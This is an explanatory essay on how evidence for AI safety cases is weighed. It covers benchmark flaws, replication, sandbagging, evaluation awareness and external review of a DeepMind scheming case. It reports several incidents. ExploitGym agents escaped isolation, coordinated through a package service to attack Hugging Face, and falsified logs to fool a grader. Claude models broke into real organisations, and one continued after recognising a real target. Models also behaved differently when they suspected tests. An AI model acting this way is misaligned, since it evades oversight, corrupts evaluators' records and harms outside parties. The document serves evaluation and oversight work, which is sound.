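The chance that M is capable never rises in the table, because a model with no ability would produce a clean result every time. The line-up problem would return if the company made the weaker claim that M rarely succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts has less than a 1 percent chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. If the company had good reason to expect a few successes and saw none, it should check whether the grader works.

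### Rerunning a script on stored outputs

The easiest way to reproduce E1 is to run the company's grading script on the 60 stored transcripts. If the script is a fixed program and the company reported its output honestly, the result will be 0 out of 60 whether or not M is capable. Because that result is equally likely either way, it doesn't change the odds, and the chance that M is capable stays at 9.3 percent.

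The rerun does rule out a botched or invented score. Suppose there was a 2 percent chance that the company would have reported zero regardless of what the transcripts contained. The chance that M is capable would then be 9.9 percent before the rerun and 9.3 percent after a successful one. That reduction is worth an afternoon's work, but a new campaign would lower the chance to 8.0 percent, because M would get 60 more chances to succeed.

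Biostatisticians reached a similar view after two decades of campaigning for researchers to share data and code. Peng and Hicks (2020), in *Reproducible Research*, point out that someone can run an analysis without looking at the code or data, and so learn only that the code produces the claimed results. They regard reproducibility as a way to let people inspect an analysis, and warn that it does not show whether the analysis is valid. Leek and Peng (2015), in *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong*, list some problems a perfectly reproducible analysis can have, including poor study design, missing data and an overlooked variable that distorts the result.

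### Benchmarks that were repeatably wrong

AI testing has had large errors of this kind. Bjarnason and colleagues ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, 60,000 times to measure random variation. Those runs could not show whether the benchmark's own tests were correct, and many of the tests were wrong.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs of each. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description.

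The most common flaw, in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was a test that required some detail of one particular solution. One test loaded a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the problem description, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had given its function a different name. A further 18.8 percent had tests for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests checked the fixes for three.

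The 59.4 percent figure covers only problems that were hard for o3. The flawed problems that OpenAI found make up about 16 percent of all 500 in the benchmark. Still, someone who saw a model fail one of them 64 times would have had good reason to think that the model lacked the skill. This is the dangerous direction of error for an inability argument, because it makes a model look less able than it is.

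The same benchmark also had an error that raised scores instead of lowering them. Its problems and solutions are public, and every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some of them from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning drew on training data for a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. Contamination like this biases scores as consistently as faulty tests do.

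OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI notes that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

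FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Where a problem's stored answer was wrong, a model that solved it correctly would have been marked wrong in every run.

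Epoch AI had previously given a random sample of problems a second review and estimated that about 1 in 20 needed correction. The two figures may not cover exactly the same faults, but an eightfold difference suggests that even careful authors can be badly wrong about the quality of their own test. The company should consider this when it chooses a value for *a*.

A benchmark with hundreds of problems can be useful even when many of them are flawed, because the good ones still separate strong models from weak ones. E1 uses only one simulated network, so if that network is flawed, there are no others to compensate.

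### Testing the same claim in a different way

An outside team can avoid repeating the company's mistakes by replicating the result with its own network and elicitation methods. Suppose its methods are also 80 percent likely to bring out M's full ability, independently of whether the company's methods did. A capable M then has a 24 percent chance of getting through each team's campaign (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2). After one clean campaign from each team, the chance that M is capable is 2.4 percent, compared with 8.0 percent after two clean campaigns with the company's methods.

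Chris Drummond, a machine-learning researcher at Canada's National Research Council, made a stronger version of this argument when his field began asking authors to publish their code. In *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, Drummond (2009) argues that running the same code again is the weakest possible confirmation of a result, and that a second experiment is more powerful the more it differs from the first. He reverses the terms used here, calling reproduction "replicability" and replication "reproducibility."

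His example is the speed of light. In 1676 Rømer announced that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and proposed that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred to explain the timing by something peculiar to Jupiter and its moons. Timing Io again would not have changed their minds, because both explanations predicted the same pattern. Most scientists accepted Rømer's explanation only after 1729, when Bradley found a shift in the apparent positions of stars that a finite speed of light could explain and that had nothing to do with Jupiter.

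Drummond is right about what supports a hypothesis, but "the more different, the better" needs a qualification. A second test helps if it differs in the respect that people doubt. A team that builds a completely new network but reuses the company's prompts tests A2, the assumption that the simulation is realistic, and learns little about A1. The new test also has to be good enough to detect the ability. A careless test may differ greatly from a careful one, but its failure to find the ability is almost no evidence that the ability is absent.

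He also concludes that reproduction is not worth the effort, because at best it would help police fraud, which he considers too rare in machine learning. This argument is much less convincing for safety cases than for academic papers. A company that wants to release a model has a strong motive to find it harmless, so an easy check on whether the company reported its results correctly is worth having.

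In an online exchange about the paper, Soeren Sonnenburg, whose call for open-source software Drummond was criticising, replied that he often struggled even to get the same results as published work. Drummond accepted that this was a problem but doubted that it deserved much effort. In a safety case, it would deserve a good deal. If an outside team's new test contradicts E1, the company will want to know whether the difference comes from the network, the prompts or the grader. It can find out by swapping these parts one at a time, if it can still run the original test.

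### Arguments with several legs

Safety engineers have studied the same question for whole arguments. A multi-legged argument supports one claim with two or more separate lines of reasoning, or legs, in the hope that if one fails, another will still hold. For example, a British defence standard suggested supporting claims about critical software with both a logical proof and statistical testing.

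Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model of such a case. The claim is that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand times when called on. In the testing leg, the system passes thousands of tests, and the main assumption is that the oracle, which judges each output, is correct. In the other leg, engineers verify the software against its specification, and the main assumption is that the specification is correct. Littlewood and Wright assume that a faulty oracle passes everything, as the calculation for M does when A1 fails.

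With one plausible set of beliefs, each leg alone leaves a 12 percent chance that the claim is false, and both together leave 4.5 percent. The gain would be larger if the two doubts were independent, because an assessor could then multiply them to get 1.4 percent.

The gain depends heavily on whether the assumptions fail together. In another example, the specification has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and the system has passed verification and 4,602 tests. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.022 percent. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the same evidence leaves a doubt of 9.8 percent, more than 400 times as high. A shared failure is plausible because the same engineers might misunderstand what the system is for and write that misunderstanding into both.

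The same calculation for M shows how much a second team's clean campaign adds to confidence in safety when each team's elicitation has a 20 percent chance of failing.

| How the two teams' methods could fail | Chance that M is capable after one clean campaign each |
|---|---|
| Always together | 8.0% |
| Half of the risk comes from a cause that defeats both | 5.0% |
| Independently | 2.4% |

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which adding supporting evidence reduced confidence. In one, failure-free testing alone gave 99.96 percent confidence in the claim. Adding a successful verification, which would have raised confidence on its own, reduced it to 96.7 percent. The long run of tests without a failure had slightly increased the suspicion that the oracle was faulty, and therefore that the specification was too, and passing verification against a wrong specification does not support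 the claim. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold the beliefs this example requires, so it is best read as a warning against assuming that every extra leg of an argument must help.

For AI systems, legs that look separate can easily share an assumption. The company, a government institute and a hired team of hackers might each test M with different tasks and tools, but M could mislead all of them if it can recognise a test and fails on purpose. A monitor that stops network attacks would be a more independent leg, because it could make M safe to use even if C0 were false. The monitor would still not be fully independent of the tests, since a model skilled enough to fool its testers might also be skilled enough to get past the monitor.

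### What outsiders can find in released files

A company can answer much of this by releasing its code, prompts and transcripts, because outsiders can then read them as well as repeat the runs. They might notice that A1 is false, perhaps because half of the runs hit a time limit or because the prompt didn't mention that M had a command line.

Such a reading can add more confidence than any number of repeats. Suppose a skilled reviewer has a 50 percent chance of spotting the flaw if A1 is false. If the reviewer studies the files and finds nothing, the chance that A1 is true rises from 80 to 89 percent. Together with the one clean campaign, this lowers the chance that M is capable to about 6 percent, below the 7.9 percent floor for repeating the test. If the reviewer only runs the script and confirms the score, the chance that M is capable stays at 9.3 percent.

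A case from cancer research shows both the value of such a reading and how long it can take. In 2006, Potti and colleagues claimed that patterns of gene activity could predict which patients would respond to chemotherapy. Keith Baggerly, Kevin Coombes and Jing Wang could reproduce the published results only by deliberately putting errors into their own code, which showed them what the original mistakes were. Peng and Hicks observe that the mistakes might otherwise have gone undiscovered. They also estimate that if Potti's team had released its code, the critics would have saved only a few months. The paper was retracted after years of further investigation.

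Somebody also has to look for flaws in a published benchmark. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each problem. Anyone could have read the test that required `get_annotation`, but OpenAI didn't publish its audit until 18 months later. Outsiders were quicker with SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

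Epoch AI kept nearly all of FrontierMath's problems private so that models couldn't learn the answers, and only twelve are public. Most outsiders therefore had no chance to find the errors. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI, which commissioned 300 of the problems, could see the questions and solutions for all but 50 of those. The errors came to light when Epoch began its own AI-assisted review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May 2026 the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The company faces the same choice with its simulated network. If it publishes the network, more people can look for mistakes, but M's successors may train on the solution.

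Some failures of A1 do not appear in the files. If a different prompt would have led M to complete the attack but none of the testers thought of it, the transcripts will contain 60 ordinary failed attempts. A reviewer would have to think of that prompt and then need access to M to try it.

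## Which assumptions can no record settle?

Several flaws, such as a prompt that nobody tried, could invalidate the company's argument without showing up in its records, and keeping more records wouldn't help with any of them. To find out where records would help, the company can ask of each assumption whether the records would look different if it were false.

If the records would look different were the assumption false, a reader can use them to confirm or refute it. Otherwise, reading them can't change the odds, just as regrading the stored transcripts left the chance that M is capable at 9.3 percent.

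The table applies the question to the four assumptions in the invented example and to one about training. Suppose the company checks M's chain of thought, the reasoning M writes out before it answers, for signs that M is failing on purpose. The company then assumes that no grader saw this text during training, because a grader that did could have rewarded M for reasoning that merely looked good.

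| Assumption | What the records would show if it were false | Can they settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1: the testers drew out M's full ability | The same 60 failures, unless a tool was missing or the runs crashed | Only the part about what the testers did |
| A2: the simulation resembles real networks | The same simulator, hash and score | Only whether the company copied the layout it says it copied |
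| A3: the tested set-up is the one in use | A hash that doesn't match | Almost entirely |
| A4: no other route to serious harm matters | No entry for the missing danger | No |
| No grader saw M's chain of thought in training | Chain-of-thought text among the grader's inputs | Yes, if somebody looks |

Records are good evidence of process, such as which files ran and what a grader received, but poor evidence for claims about the outside world or about how M would behave in untested circumstances.

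A1 mixes the two, so it should be split into separate claims. The first might be "the testers tried 40 prompts, gave M a command line and trained it on examples of successful attacks", which a reviewer can check against the logs in an afternoon. The second is "no further effort would have raised M's score". If the two stay joined, a reader who sees how hard the testers worked may accept the second without evidence.

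### Dangers missing from the list

A record covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, concentrates on six ways the model could cause serious harm from inside an organisation, including planting flaws in code for later models to exploit and copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic believes these six are "sufficiently representative" of the risks the document is meant to cover. A reader can check the reasoning about each one, but doing so would not show whether an important seventh is missing.

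Comparing lists made separately can help estimate how many dangers remain unlisted. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If two teams list *n*₁ and *n*₂ dangers and *m* appear on both lists, the same method gives an estimated total of *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. Suppose the company lists 12 dangers, an outside team lists 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 15, and the teams have found 14. If only 4 are on both lists, the estimated total rises to 30, and the teams have found 18.

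The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every danger is equally easy to think of. Neither assumption holds for people who have read the same papers, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will usually be too low. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the teams have found most of the dangers, though a small one is still a clear sign that they have missed many.

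### What a score of zero measures

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. Before July 2026, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw, which the benchmark's developers hadn't intended. Failures on an impossible task look the same in the logs as failures on a hard one, so they could be mistaken for a limit of the models' ability. ExploitGym therefore had the same fault as the invented network that nobody could break into.

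The two figures also suggest an error in the opposite direction. Thirty percent of 898 is about 269 tasks, but the models had failed to answer only 198. If the estimate is right, the models had found the correct flag on at least about 70 tasks that they couldn't have solved in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so it would have counted these as successes.

To find out what a test measures, its developer needs test-takers whose ability is already known, and no skilled person has tried the company's simulated network. If skilled attackers finish it and untrained people don't, M's score of zero would be some evidence that M lacks the skills of an attacker.

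Some dangers have no safe equivalent to test first. Anthropic concedes that none of its capability tests for Mythos Preview directly captures the tasks its six pathways would require. In SHADE-Arena, one of the substitute tests, the model must complete a secret side task without being detected. The prompt contains the instructions for the side task, which may make the model more likely to mention them. A model with a hidden goal of its own would have no such instructions in its prompt, so the test may be harder than the real situation and understate the model's ability to keep secrets.

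In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require enough material for others to check these claims. They cite research showing that comparisons of attack success rates often rest on measurements with low validity, and they call reproducibility the standard way to find and correct such distortions. Reproducibility can do this if someone reads the released prompts and scoring rules and notices a bad question, but not if they only rerun the evaluation.

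### Whether the model was trying

A transcript of M failing on purpose could be identical to a transcript of M doing its best. The chain of thought might reveal that the failure was deliberate, but Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. Its narrower claim about Mythos Preview is that the model probably isn't doing long, step-by-step reasoning about a topic that its written reasoning leaves out. That would make an elaborate deception harder to hide, but deciding to fail a test may not take many steps.

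On SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in about 3.8 percent of the runs with long chains of thought, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic took two steps to find out whether the model was holding back:

- It searched for prompts that would raise the score, and found no significant improvement.
- It tested a version trained to comply with harmful requests, which did slightly worse.

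These results are evidence against the explanation that the model was quietly refusing a task it considered harmful. Anthropic says it cannot rule out sandbagging for other reasons, because it did not train the model on the task itself and the model can probably tell that these are tests. Anthropic believes that training on the task would make the model unrealistically good at secrecy, because it would reward the model for evading a monitor that reads its reasoning.

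The results of further training are easier to interpret for a hacking test, because the grader can check success directly. If M has the ability and is holding back, rewarding it for successes on other simulated networks may bring the ability out quickly. If M avoids ever succeeding, it will never earn the reward, and the testers would first have to train it on examples written by people. They should also give the same training to a model known to be a poor hacker. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught them something new.

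The company can measure how well its testers detect a model that is holding back. It could train ten copies of M to fail on purpose, mix them with models that can't do the attack, and ask the testers to pick out the copies. If they caught eight, the company would have a better basis than guesswork for the probabilities it uses to weigh E1. But with only ten copies, the 95 percent interval for the detection rate would run from about 44 to 97 percent, and a copy trained to fail may be easier to catch than a model that came to hold back without being deliberately trained to.

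### Whether the model knew it was a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, matters even if the model does not deliberately hide its abilities. A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews early signs that models can recognise when they are being tested. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked, unprompted, that it was being tested while looking for information in a set of documents. A later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could recognise alignment tests and often understood exactly what they were for.

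The problem affected the results of Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI. The researchers trained two models to read and reason about a set of principles against scheming before acting. OpenAI reports that covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. However, both models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, with the rate rising from 2.3 to 4.5 percent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini. The researchers thought this increase probably explained part of the drop in covert actions.

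In a separate run, OpenAI trained a model for capability alone, with no safety training. The rate at which it mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, so a model can become more alert to safety tests without being trained on them. The researchers also added remarks about testing to the models' reasoning and removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed. This is better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than the percentages are, because the researchers changed the remarks but not the task.

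Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. They found that such reasoning increased during capability training in OpenAI's o3 and newer models, across many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues, also concludes that models "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly".

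All the percentages count what models wrote. A transcript with no remark about testing may come from a model that didn't detect the test, or from one that detected it and didn't mention it. A remark about testing also doesn't show that the model can recognize a test. A model that mentions possible testing in 20 percent of its tests and 20 percent of its ordinary work can't tell the two apart.

The company could rebuild some of the engineers' real sessions as tests and compare how often M mentions testing in these, in its ordinary tests and in live use. It could also repeat the experiment of editing M's reasoning. If M never attacks the simulated network when its remark about testing is left in, but sometimes succeeds when the remark is removed, the 60 failures in E1 are nearly worthless as evidence.

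People who work on these tests disagree about how serious the problem is. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. Both could be right, because Mallen was talking about current models and Selsam about where testing is heading.

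### Whether the result holds in use

Mallen is less optimistic about transfer, and said it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings tested. For example, Anthropic reports that the most worrying behaviour in early trials of Mythos Preview appeared during complex work inside the company, not in its evaluation suite. Anthropic had not been aware of how much risk the model posed when it first let staff use it.

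A test can miss behavior that occurs in use because the behavior is rare. If M does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, a test of 60 runs has a 0.6 percent chance of including an example. Engineers who run 10,000 sessions a week would see about one example a week.

Another reason is that models in use work alongside other agents, while E1 tested M alone. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that more factors cause results to vary as testers move from a single model to a full system and then to several agents. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents together did things that, in METR's judgement, even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. An inability argument based on single agents would have been wrong about the group.

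No record of the test can settle whether its results transfer to use, but later records of use can supply evidence. The company might write down how often it expects M to try to exceed its permissions, then give M to five engineers for a month. A rate far above the prediction would refute A2 or A3, or at least show that the company doesn't understand its model. A rate at or below the prediction would be weaker evidence, since a serious opportunity for harm may not arise in a month. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could in principle avoid any noticeable bad behaviour for many months after release, though it considers this very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models.

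### Two tests that were not isolated

Whether a model was isolated is a fact about process, so records should reveal when isolation fails. In 2026, records at both OpenAI and Anthropic did reveal such failures, but only after the models had broken into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI ran its ExploitGym agents in sandboxes without internet access but let them install software from an internal package service. It intended most agents to work separately, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had used the service as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

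Evidence against the isolation assumption had existed for weeks. OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. An agent reached the internet on 26 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

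The package service failed on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and rebuilt the service, which cleared the message board. The leaders handling the incident didn't realise what the agents had been using it for. OpenAI resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had made a new board. The company did not connect their activity to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. OpenAI had records that would have refuted its assumption, but the people deciding whether to continue were not the ones who understood those records.

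The message board also undermines any score from those runs, because the runs were no longer independent. Once agents share discoveries, hundreds of runs may amount to one long attempt, and a success in one transcript may depend on another agent's work.

The records were not entirely trustworthy either. The agents wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts to check how they had found the answer, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined, in which an agent had made the log show a different command from the one that ran. All of these were small and obvious trials. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. The sorting question therefore needs the condition that a record is good evidence about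 a model only if the model couldn't change it. In M's case, the evaluation platform should write its logs to a machine that M cannot reach.

Anthropic made a simpler mistake. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

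The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed them until July. Once Anthropic began looking, it found all three by the following day. A random check would probably have missed them, since reading 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have given about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six runs. Anthropic found them because it searched for one particular failure. Trying to connect to an outside address from each test machine before the first run might have exposed the mistake without any transcripts.

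The transcripts also record the models' reasoning about whether the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but decided against it, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model decided that its target was real and stopped. In these runs, models did real damage at least partly because they believed they were in a test, whereas testers usually worry that a model will behave well because it suspects one.

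### An error in the history of training

Anthropic tries to keep a model's chain of thought hidden from the code that scores the model in training, with a limited exception for some data from earlier models. In April 2026 it disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to that code in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

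Such mistakes had happened before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected far fewer episodes, and a case with Claude Opus 4 that seems to have come from unclear priorities. Redwood argues that such mistakes make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence of its intentions, but that the immediate damage was limited because Anthropic's safety claims didn't depend much on that reasoning. The damage would be much greater to an argument that relied on M's innocent-looking chain of thought to show that M isn't sandbagging.

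Redwood suggests that somebody could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what the scoring code received. With 8 percent of episodes affected, the chance of seeing none in 100 is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. But the reader would have to know what to look for, and the method is much worse for rare errors. Redwood puts the earlier Opus 4.6 error at under 0.01 percent of samples, so 100 examples would have had at most a 1 percent chance of including it. For rare errors, Redwood proposes changing only the chain of thought in a large number of stored episodes and checking whether the score changes, which would show that the scoring code can see the reasoning.

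These checks can establish what the scoring code received but not what the model learned from it. Anthropic says that the error may have affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets, but that it doesn't know whether it did. One way to find out is an ablation test, in which researchers retrain a model without the suspect material and compare the two versions. METR considers such tests helpful for the most thorough investigations of misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Retraining a frontier model for this would be very expensive, so a developer would more likely use a small model and then have to assume that the large one had learned the same thing.

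## How do outside reviewers test a safety case?

When records can't show whether an assumption is true, someone has to judge whether the argument for it is good enough. The company's staff are poor judges of the case for M because they wrote it and want to use the model. An outsider has less reason to want a particular answer, but can easily produce a long list of complaints and still miss the step that matters.

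Outside reviewers can use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues applied it to Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They concluded that the case had important gaps as support for a high-stakes deployment decision. Reproducing DeepMind's test scores would resolve few of their objections.

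### What Assurance 2.0 requires

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want a safety case to give an indefeasible justification, meaning one with no remaining defeaters. Nobody could ever confirm this, so in practice they require less. The people responsible must have dealt with every doubt they identified and be confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. They may leave a doubt open if they have examined it and deliberately accepted it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, treat this as the point at which authors and reviewers can stop. This standard is usable, but people disagree about which doubts are credible, so the result depends on who judges them.

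A reviewer of the case for M would start with its scope. C0 is about "internal coding", so the reviewer needs to know which engineers will use M and with what permissions, and what decision the case is meant to support.

Reviewers next check the logic. Most safety cases contain inductive steps, in which the sub-claims support the claim above them without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that true sub-claims guarantee a true conclusion. This usually takes an extra premise, called a side-claim. For example, C0 guarantees that M is safe enough to use only if A4 is also true and no other route to serious harm matters. An author who can't yet support the side-claim should put a placeholder in the diagram so that nobody forgets the gap.

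Some steps rely on a general technique, such as the formula that turned 60 failures into an upper bound of 4.9 percent on M's success rate. Bloomfield and Rushby call the justification for such a technique a "theory" and keep it in a separate document that experts can check once and many safety cases can cite. The reviewer then only has to confirm that the technique suits this case. The formula assumes independent runs, so a reviewer would ask whether M's runs could have shared information.

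To weigh a piece of evidence, the reviewer asks how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)],

where *e* is the evidence and *c* is the claim. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the evidence is worthless. Take the claim that M is incapable of the attack, and suppose again that A1 is 80 percent likely. An incapable model always produces a clean campaign, and a capable one does so 24 percent of the time, so E1 scores (1 − 0.24)/(1 + 0.24), or about 0.61. Regrading the stored transcripts with the same program scores zero. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating these figures. They think that "low", "medium" and "high" are enough to make a reviewer consider what else could explain the evidence.

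The reviewer also looks for two kinds of defeaters. An undercutting defeater, such as the suspicion that M failed on purpose, breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as M's four successes on the first version of the network. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a score called a Baconian probability, written 8|10 if the author has resolved eight of ten defeaters. However, the score doesn't specify how much confidence each resolved defeater should add, and an author could improve it by inventing trivial defeaters and resolving them.

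Some doubts will remain, and for each one someone has to estimate how likely it is to matter and how bad the result would be, decide whether to accept the risk, and record the decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds a category for doubts about things the developer can't control, such as the chance that someone else publishes a better prompting method, and suggests monitoring the system in use as one way to manage them.

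Bloomfield and Rushby expect reviewers to understand why the system is supposed to be safe and to examine a few parts of the case in depth, rather than rebuild all of it. Reviewers should finish with a "sentencing statement" that gives their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision.

Assurance 2.0 has a serious limitation for systems that use machine learning. A safety case can only document reasons for safety that already exist in the system's design, and the method's inventors, Bloomfield and Rushby, warn that finding such reasons after the fact may be infeasible for these systems. If they are right, a reviewer using the method will reject most safety cases for frontier models, however carefully the developer has written them.

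### The difficulty of putting a number on confidence

A manager might reasonably ask the reviewers how confident they are, as a percentage. That figure can matter more than anything else in the case. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1 in 100,000 if the argument about M is right and 1 in 50 if it is wrong. If the reviewers are 90 percent confident in the argument, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 1 in 500, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

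Calculating the 90 percent is the hard part. The obvious method is to estimate confidence in each piece of evidence and multiply the estimates together, working up the diagram. With twenty independent sub-claims at 95 percent each, this gives 36 percent. If the sub-claims might not be independent, the safe method is to add up the doubts. Twenty doubts of 5 percent total 100 percent, which leaves no guaranteed confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed both methods but no longer recommend either for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly depend on the content of the argument (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025).

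Other methods of calculating confidence have the opposite fault. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve of them and showed that each could give implausible results. In one example, a system is safe if its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 to 0.01 percent, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent.

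Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids this because reviewers check the logic before calculating anything. Reviewers would not accept a side-claim with 0.01 percent confidence as true, so they would never start the calculation. The method also combines sub-claims according to how they relate, for instance whether they cover separate dangers or address the same danger in different ways.

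This settles the extreme example but not the less extreme ones. If a reviewer is 70 percent sure of A4, someone still has to decide whether to treat A4 as true. If they do, the calculation goes ahead and confidence that M is safe to use can't exceed 70 percent. Otherwise there is no number to report, so the decision about A4 matters more than the calculation.

Verbal and numerical risk estimates can both mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out engineers' serious doubts. A sensible compromise is to report a range and the one or two assumptions that affect it most.

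### DeepMind's argument, premise by premise

DeepMind's paper, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to the reviewers' account, the argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness covers what a model knows about itself and its surroundings, and whether it can use that knowledge.
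2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

DeepMind bases its claim about stealth on a comparison with employees. It assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, and that a company will oversee its AI agents at least as closely as its staff. If so, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to carry out sabotage. DeepMind bases its claim about situational awareness on what it calls expert consensus.

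For the second part, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth, which included having Gemini cover its tracks after a subversive act, phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it, and steer a person towards a bad decision. Gemini generally did worse on these tests than a small group of people. DeepMind also ran eleven tests of situational awareness, and Gemini failed too many to reach DeepMind's threshold.

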